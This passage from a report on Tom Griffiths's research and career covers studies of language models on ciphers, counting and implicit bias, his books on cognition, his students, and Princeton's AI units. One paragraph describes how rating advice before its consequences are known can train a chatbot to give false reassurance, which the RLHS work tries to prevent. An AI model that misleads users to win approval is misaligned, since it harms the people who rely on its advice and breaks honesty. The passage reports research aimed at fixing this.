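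To vary the prior while keeping the task the same, the researchers started with 100 sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, producing "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Then they shuffled the words to make the sentences even less probable. A person who knows the cipher would decode each letter the same way every time. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most probable sentences correctly and 13% of the least probable.

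The table shows some of GPT-4's other scores. Pig Latin is a children's language game in which players move a word's first consonants to the end and add "ay".

| Task | What differed | More probable version | Less probable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Put a list of words in reverse order | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | The answer | 83% | 2% |
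| Encode with a shift of 13 | The starting text | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The variant of the game | 42% | 23% |

Performance also depended on how often a task appears in the training text. The researchers found that the most common shifts in a large sample of web pages are 13, 1 and 3, the last because Julius Caesar used it. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages correctly with each of these shifts and fewer than 3% with any other. When a sentence beginning "Well, it was not exactly planned" was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." On another rare shift it answered with Hamlet's "To be or not to be". When the likelihood gives almost no guidance, the answer depends mostly on the prior, and famous quotations have a high prior probability.

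The probability of the starting text usually had little effect, except when the models had to give a public figure's birthday. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so a model can only answer if the date appeared in its training text.

Language models handle text in chunks rather than letters, which could make ciphers an unfair test. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 spelled over 99% of 1,000 words correctly, and difficulty with letters could not easily explain why the same cipher became harder when the answer was less probable. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to work step by step, it did much better overall but still did worse when the answer was less probable. They expected a model that could run a computer program to do well, since a program applies the same rule to every sentence. Their claim was that language models would find some versions of these tasks harder than others, not that the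 models could not do them.

McCoy and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, which limits what the study shows about how human and machine minds differ. People also read probable sentences more easily and do better on tasks they have practised. The team suspects that these effects would be weaker in people because they can apply an explicit rule, but acknowledges that it cannot make strong claims without a fair comparison.

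### Reasoning models and counting

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, and the same five researchers tested it within weeks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1 decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. It was almost as accurate on the least probable sentences as GPT-4 had been on the most probable, but it was still much more accurate on probable sentences than on improbable ones.

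The difference between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared. o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But it produced far more hidden reasoning for the second-letter task, and when McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder, the difference in accuracy returned. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also did better on ciphers with a shift of 13 than on those with a shift of 12, except when the sentences were the most probable ones.

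The original study had also found that models counted the words in a list most accurately when the total was a multiple of ten, because people write those numbers more often. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models a harder counting task. They showed each model a string of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated between commas, and found the length up to which it usually counted exactly. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 counted correctly up to 317 items, with a few errors, and then failed abruptly.

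Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. With it on, the typical model produced 224 times as much text, but the median counting limit stayed the same. A person counting a long row of objects can mark their place, but a written note such as "50 so far" helps little when every item looks the same. The models had no tools, so the results do not apply to a system that can write a short program to count.

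Many of the wrong answers were round numbers whatever the true total, which fits the 2023 prediction about probable text. But Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave an answer exactly 100 too low, and half of its errors were still of this kind when it had to write the number in words. A preference for common numbers would not explain answering 143 when the total is 243. Dai and Fan suggest that language models have a limited capacity to keep a running summary of a task, which would be a separate weakness.

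These results support part of Griffiths's view, that machine abilities are uneven by human standards. A person with a pencil can keep counting for as long as they have the patience, while some of the most capable AI systems of 2026 lose count after a few hundred letters. The results provide less evidence about his explanation for human intelligence, because Dai and Fan did not vary any of the three limits.

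### Stereotypes behind neutral answers

The work on ciphers left out the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model to suit human preferences, partly to stop it repeating stereotypes. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), published in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Xuechunzi Bai, Angelina Wang, Ilia Sucholutsky and Griffiths investigated how thoroughly this adjustment removes bias.

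The Implicit Association Test, a method from social psychology, measures how much faster people pair words that fit stereotypes than words that don't. Many people show this difference even though they sincerely reject stereotypes. Bai and colleagues adapted the test for language models by looking at a model's choice of words instead of its speed. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes how a model might be asked to match the names John and Sara with words such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen". Most of the models passed direct tests of bias but still produced racist, sexist and other stereotyped pairings.

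Matching words does no harm by itself, and a model forced to choose may simply pick the pairing most common in its training text, so the researchers also looked for bias in decisions. The explanation for the bias would still be much the same as for the ciphers. Even simple programs that record which words occur near each other in ordinary text reproduce many of the associations that psychologists find in people.

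Other researchers have found the same gap. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports little stereotyping in direct answers and a lot in indirect tests for every model it covers, including ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap may be narrower in newer systems. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering reduces implicit bias in some cases but not all.

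Griffiths's most recent work on the subject returns to the 2006 idea that researchers can infer people's priors from their answers. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) first applied it to ciphers. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. The strings contained no hidden message, so every shift was equally plausible and any preference had to come from the model.

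The calculation is simple when the question gives no evidence. For each of m questions, take the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of a reference answer, and call it y. The estimated preference is

u = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ) / (m + c)

where c is a small constant that pulls the estimate towards treating all answers alike. This is close to a plain average. All three models had clear preferences. One of Google's Gemma models strongly favoured a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues think may reflect the fame of Caesar's cipher.

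They then used a standard set of questions about social groups that give too little information for an answer, so the right response is "unknown". The usual score depends on how far stereotyped answers outnumber answers that go against the stereotype. A model that gave 50% stereotyped answers, 40% of the opposite kind and 10% "unknown" would have the same ten-point gap as one that gave 15%, 5% and 80%, although the first guesses 90% of the time and the second 20%.

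Cheng and colleagues found a real case of this in a Gemma model that had similar scores on disability and religion. On disability, it seldom answered "unknown" and guessed both for and against the stereotype. On religion, it usually answered "unknown", but its remaining answers leaned towards the stereotype. A developer would need to fix overconfidence in the first case and a slant in the second. Cheng and colleagues tested only small models and questions with no useful evidence. They have yet to show that the method works when a question contains useful evidence, where it would have to separate the model's prior from a sensible response to that evidence.

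### Feedback after the consequences

In the later stage of training, developers usually have people or other AI systems rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has a weakness if raters judge advice before anyone knows how it turned out. For example, a customer might ask a shop's chatbot whether a camera works under water. At first, the customer might rate a false "yes" 9 out of 10 and an honest "I don't know" only 6. After the camera has flooded, the customer might give the false answer 2 and the honest one 8. Training on the first ratings encourages false reassurance.

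In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Griffiths and colleagues proposed showing raters the likely consequences of an AI system's advice before they judge it. The consequences are simulated, because waiting for real ones would be slow. The researchers tested the method on three tasks in which an AI system acts as a consultant, and also ran experiments with people. Users did significantly better with advice from a model trained this way than with advice from one trained on immediate ratings, and they remained highly satisfied. There was also some evidence that the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training.

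The ChefWorld robot of 2017 had a related problem, since it had to infer a person's goal from her actions. A rating is also evidence of what someone wants, but poor evidence if the person has been misled. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over a long time and many stages. A model that advises on careers or medical treatment would need much better forecasts than one that sells cameras.

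## Books, students and leadership of Princeton's AI programmes

Griffiths has published four books, three of them with co-authors. Two are for general readers and two are for students and researchers.

### *Algorithms to Live By* and the textbook

*Algorithms to Live By* (2016) applies computer science to everyday decisions. Griffiths wrote it with the writer Brian Christian, his co-author on a 2008 paper about iterated learning. People and computers both have to act with limited time and memory, so a procedure that makes good use of a computer's time may also be good advice for a person. Griffiths said on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape* that the book presents the ideas behind resource rationality without using the term. He also said that computer science is in some ways a better guide to rationality than economics.

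The first chapter is about when to stop searching and choose. Suppose a woman looking for a flat will see n of them in random order. She must take each one on the spot or lose it, and she can judge it only against those she has already seen. If she wants the best one, she should look at the first r flats without taking any, and then take the next one that is better than all of those.

To find r, start with the position of the best flat, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the order. It comes k-th with probability 1/n. When it comes after the first r, she gets it only if she has not already taken another, which means that the best of the k − 1 flats before it must have been among the r she rejected. The probability of that is r/(k − 1). Adding up all the positions after r gives

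P(best) = (r/n) × [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)]

When n is large, the sum in brackets is close to ln(n/r). If x is the share of flats she rejects at the start, her chance of getting the best flat is about −x ln x, which is greatest when x = 1/e, or about 37%. Her chance is then also about 37%, so even the best strategy fails more often than it succeeds.

The rule assumes there is no penalty for viewing flats. The table uses invented point values to show what happens with ten flats if she gains 100 points for finding the best one and loses 5 points for every flat she views.

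| Flats rejected at the start | Chance of getting the best | Average number viewed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 28% | 3.8 | **9.1** |
| 2 | 37% | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| 3 | **40%** | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 40% | 8.0 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 37% | 8.7 | −6.4 |

If viewings were free, she should reject the first three flats, but at 5 points a visit she should reject only the first. Someone who seems to settle too early may be allowing for the effort of searching, which is how Lieder and Griffiths explain anchoring. The rule also assigns no value to finding the second-best flat, which few people looking for a home would accept.

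Amazon and *MIT Technology Review* put the book on their lists of the best of 2016. Griffiths also writes in his CV that the television quiz *Jeopardy* used it in a question and that the Brooklyn art-rock group Foyer Red based a song on it.

*Bayesian Models of Cognition* (2024) is a textbook for people who want to build such models. Griffiths wrote it with Tenenbaum and Nick Chater, a British psychologist who had helped him answer Bowers and Davis in 2012. Its subtitle, "Reverse Engineering the Mind", describes the method of starting from what people can do and working back to the problem they are solving and the knowledge they need to solve it.

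Critics of this approach often ask where the priors come from. Griffiths told Carroll that the answer depends on the task. When people interpret a sentence or a scene, their priors come mostly from what they have learned about the world. When a child learns a first language, the prior includes whatever is innate and everything the child has learned from sources other than speech. That prior is harder to specify because nobody can look it up in public records the way Griffiths and Tenenbaum looked up film earnings.

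### *The Laws of Thought*

Griffiths wrote *The Laws of Thought* (February 2026) alone, for readers who may never have heard of cognitive science. In the *Tom Griffiths five way interview* (2026), he calls it his "love letter to cognitive science". The book is a history of attempts to describe thinking with mathematics and follows three frameworks: rules and symbols, neural networks, and probability.

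The history of rules and symbols begins with Aristotle, who worked out which simple arguments are valid. For example, if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C. In the seventeenth century Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz tried to turn such arguments into arithmetic so that a machine could do the reasoning. He gave each term a number, and one category belonged to another if its number was divisible by the other's. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, "human" can be 6, and all humans are animals because 6 is divisible by 2. Aristotle's argument also works, because if A's number is divisible by B's and B's is divisible by C's, then A's is divisible by C's.

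"No fish is a cat" is harder to express with numbers, because any two numbers have a common multiple, which would stand for something that is both a fish and a cat. Leibniz tried giving each term two numbers instead of one, but he never got the whole system to work. Griffiths told Carroll that Leibniz's unpublished notes break off when an argument fails and resume later with another attempt.

George Boole, an English schoolmaster, succeeded in the nineteenth century with a different algebra, and Griffiths took his title from Boole's second book on the subject. If a and b are categories, ab means the things that belong to both. "All A are B" becomes a = ab, because restricting A to things that are also B removes nothing. "All B are C" becomes b = bc. Then

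a = ab = a(bc) = (ab)c = ac

and a = ac means that all A are C.

In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used logic as a theory of human thought. Their program, the Logic Theorist, proved mathematical theorems by following rules. American Scientist's *Frameworks of the Mind* (2026), a review of the book, recounts how Simon tried out the program before any computer had run it. He gave his wife, his three children and some graduate students each a card with part of the program on it, and they worked through proofs step by step. In the same decade Noam Chomsky described the grammar of human languages with formal rules.

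Rules turned out to have two weaknesses. First, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that few everyday categories have definitions. An armchair is certainly furniture, for example, but people are less sure about a rug. Second, children hear far too little speech to work out rules as complicated as Chomsky's. Chomsky concluded that they must be born with strong constraints on the languages they can learn.

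Neural networks deal with the first weakness by representing objects as points in a space. An armchair is close to the point for "furniture" and a rug is further away. Each point is a list of numbers, and a network computes by turning one list into another. Marvin Minsky built a network that could learn in the basement of Harvard's psychology department, but abandoned the idea after calculating that a useful one would have to be ridiculously large. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, then found a way to train simple networks, which he called perceptrons. The American Mathematical Society's *Notices* printed an excerpt from this part of the book as *Perceptrons, Learning from Mistakes, and a Step Towards AI* (2026).

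A basic perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. It adjusts the weights after each mistake. Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that for some tasks no set of weights will work. One such task is to output yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are v and w and the threshold is t, then t must be at least zero for the perceptron to output no when both inputs are off. For it to output yes when either input is on alone, v and w must each be greater than t. But then v + w is also greater than t, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both are on.

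A network with more layers can do the task. In the 1980s, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues found an effective way to train one using the chain rule, a piece of calculus that goes back to Leibniz. Today's language models are enormous versions of such networks. Minsky was wrong to think the idea was hopeless because of the size required, though he was right about the size.

Probability theory began with gambling, and in the eighteenth century Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace applied it to belief. Griffiths presents it as an extension of logic. Two statements, P and Q, allow four possible worlds, and logic can only rule worlds out. Probability theory also gives each one a number. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that both statements are true, 10% that only P is, 20% that only Q is, and 30% that neither is. If she learns that P is true, only the first two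 worlds remain, and the probability of Q becomes

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%

If she also knew for certain that P implies Q, she could rule out the second world and the probability of Q would be 100%, as in ordinary logic.

Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today* (2026) quotes Griffiths's description of probability as a thread "intertwined with" the other two threads. Shepard's law of generalisation, his example of a universal law in psychology, illustrates this connection. The law states that people, rats and pigeons are less likely to generalise from one object to another the further apart the two are in a psychological space. Shepard derived this relationship between generalisation and distance from Bayes' rule.

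Griffiths fits the frameworks together using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system has to solve, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Logic and probability describe the ideal solution, an artificial neural network is a procedure that approximates it, and brain cells or computer chips carry out the procedure. Theories at these levels can all be right as long as they are compatible. Griffiths does not expect anyone to find a single way that the brain performs Bayesian inference, because there are many ways to approximate it and different ones suit different circumstances.

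According to The Transmitter's podcast summary, *Tom Griffiths describes how neural networks, logic and probability theory together explain cognition*, Griffiths argues in the book that these three frameworks together are enough to explain mind and brain. He was more cautious with Carroll, offering candidate laws such as Bayes' rule but no numbered list. He said that many questions remain about how networks come to approximate the ideal solutions and where they fall short. But he has become more confident. In *From Descartes to Deep Learning*, he recalls telling his students that the field had learned how to ask questions about the mind but was a long way from answers. He now thinks that progress in AI is beginning to suggest some.

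The comparison with physics is weak because people often violate the laws of logic and probability, whereas nothing violates the law of gravity. Griffiths's laws describe how a mind should solve a problem, and only experiments can show how closely people follow them. Marr's scheme also allows a defender of the laws to blame any human error on the procedure people use, without questioning the ideal solution. That explanation is useful only if the proposed procedure predicts the particular error, as Lieder and Griffiths tried to do with anchoring.

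Publishers Weekly called *The Laws of Thought* "lively, enlightening" and praised Griffiths's handling of difficult mathematics. American Scientist welcomed the credit he gives to psychologists and neuroscientists at a time when technology companies get most of the attention. Brian Clegg's 2026 review gave the book five stars and said no other book had done as well at helping readers understand how people think. But Clegg found too much detail about neural networks, with too many characters, and was surprised that Bayes appears so late, given how directly his work bears on reasoning from evidence. Clegg has a point about Bayes, since half of Boole's own book on the laws of thought is about probability, even if the late appearance makes some sense in a history of psychology because psychologists were slow to adopt probability as a theory of thinking.

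### A second book in 2026, and the people Griffiths trained

*The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, by Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, was due out within a week of *The Laws of Thought*, and Griffiths told Carroll the timing was "very awkward". It is a more academic book and sets out the theory of resource rationality. The theory is Griffiths's answer to a puzzle about his two departments. Many psychologists regard people as poor decision-makers, while computer scientists regard them as the best existing example of intelligence. He jokes in a Princeton University profile that his view of human thinking changes as he walks across campus.

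A subgoal can be too close or too far away. Researchers can use the theory to work out the best distance and compare it with what people choose. Griffiths's laboratory has also analysed millions of online chess games to find out whether players think longer in harder positions and whether they use the time well.

Lieder and Callaway, his co-authors on the book, were both his doctoral students. His CV from January 2026 lists them as assistant professors, Lieder at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Callaway at Dartmouth College. In 2017 the three shared a workshop prize for a paper on how a program can learn which computations are worth doing.

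The CV names 32 former graduate students and many postdoctoral researchers, but not every entry is current. Joshua Peterson, for example, appears in one list as a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton and in the other as an assistant professor at Boston University. This report gives posts as they appear in the CV.

Anna Rafferty, an associate professor at Carleton College, worked with Griffiths on using students' actions to infer what they understand. If a student keeps moving a number to the other side of an equation without changing its sign, a program can use Bayes' rule to find the misunderstanding that best explains the student's steps. The method, inverse reinforcement learning, is similar to the one the ChefWorld robot used to infer which meal a person wanted.

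Jessica Hamrick and Vael Gates, who co-wrote the ChefWorld paper, were also Griffiths's students. Hamrick studied how people use mental simulation and became a researcher at the AI company DeepMind. Gates went into AI safety, and the CV lists a postdoctoral post at Stanford.

Tom McCoy, the lead author of the work on ciphers, was a postdoctoral researcher with Griffiths and is now an assistant professor at Yale. The two also tried to give neural networks something like a human prior. A network starts with initial weights and adjusts them as it learns. McCoy and Griffiths used a method called meta-learning to find initial weights from which a network can learn any of many languages with little data. Write w for the initial weights, Lᵢ(w) for the network's error on language i, and α for the size of a training step. With a single step of training, the aim is to choose w so that

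Σ Lᵢ(w − α∇Lᵢ(w))

is as small as possible, where ∇Lᵢ(w) points in the direction in which the error rises fastest. The expression in brackets is the set of weights after the network has practised on language i, so the method rewards a good starting point instead of good performance at the start. Researchers can then examine the starting point for clues about the biases that help people learn a language. Carroll asked whether such a head start might make AI systems less creative. Griffiths replied that it would make them less likely to find solutions unlike human ones, which could be good or bad.

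Ted Sumers, who studied how people teach through language and how a machine could learn from what they say, joined Anthropic's technical staff. Michael Chang became a researcher at OpenAI. With Griffiths and others, he had designed AI systems whose parts bid against one another for the right to act, so that good decisions could emerge without a central controller.

### Directing AI and data science at Princeton

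Griffiths directed Princeton's Center for Statistics and Machine Learning in 2023 and 2024. In 2024 he became the first director of the Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (AI Lab), with the computer scientist Olga Russakovsky as associate director. The AI Lab gave researchers in any field technical help and computing power so they could try AI methods before looking for other funding. Princeton University's *AI at Princeton* (2024) lists 300 Nvidia H100 processors, a type that companies used to train large language models, among the university's early investments in AI.

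On 1 September 2026 the university announced a larger unit, Data and Intelligent Systems (DaIS), with Griffiths and the political scientist Arthur Spirling as co-directors. Biographies from before that date give Griffiths's earlier title. According to Princeton University's *Princeton strengthens its support for AI and data science scholarship* (2026), DaIS has two divisions: Princeton AI, which grew out of the AI Lab, and Princeton Statistics and Data Science, which grew out of the centre Griffiths previously directed. The second division also includes an institute for computational science and engineering, now led by Luigi Martinelli, and an initiative for data-driven social science. It runs the university's graduate certificate and undergraduate minor in statistics and machine learning, and has taken over the services of the Survey Research Center.

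In July, The Daily Princetonian's *New data and AI unit quietly absorbs five research units* (2026) reported that Edward Freeland, the university's survey research director, had lost his job because of the merger. Some faculty members complained that the university had been secretive and had consulted too little. The student newspaper attributed the reorganisation to the university, not to Griffiths or Spirling personally.

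DaIS inherited three research initiatives from the AI Lab: AI for Accelerating Invention, Natural and Artificial Minds, and Princeton Language and Intelligence. The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora launched Princeton Language and Intelligence in September 2023, before the AI Lab had a director. The university planned two more initiatives for the autumn of 2026. The sociologist Janet Vertesi and the historian Matt Jones lead Princeton Societal AI, which brings together humanists, social scientists and computer scientists.

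Elad Hazan leads the other new initiative, AI Alignment and Safety. Griffiths co-directs the unit it belongs to but does not run it. Hazan is a professor of computer science who also directs Google DeepMind Princeton. In the Future of Life Institute's *Elad Hazan*, a short profile, he writes that competing with a superior intelligence would be very hard, but that designing mechanisms to make it aligned "may be feasible". His own approach uses regret minimisation in games. For someone who makes a series of decisions, regret is

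(total loss from the choices made) − (total loss from the best single choice in hindsight)

If a commuter tries different routes over ten days and loses 80 minutes to delays, when she would have lost 60 by sticking to the best single route, her regret is 20 minutes. With a good learning method, the average regret per decision falls towards zero, even when an opponent chooses the conditions.
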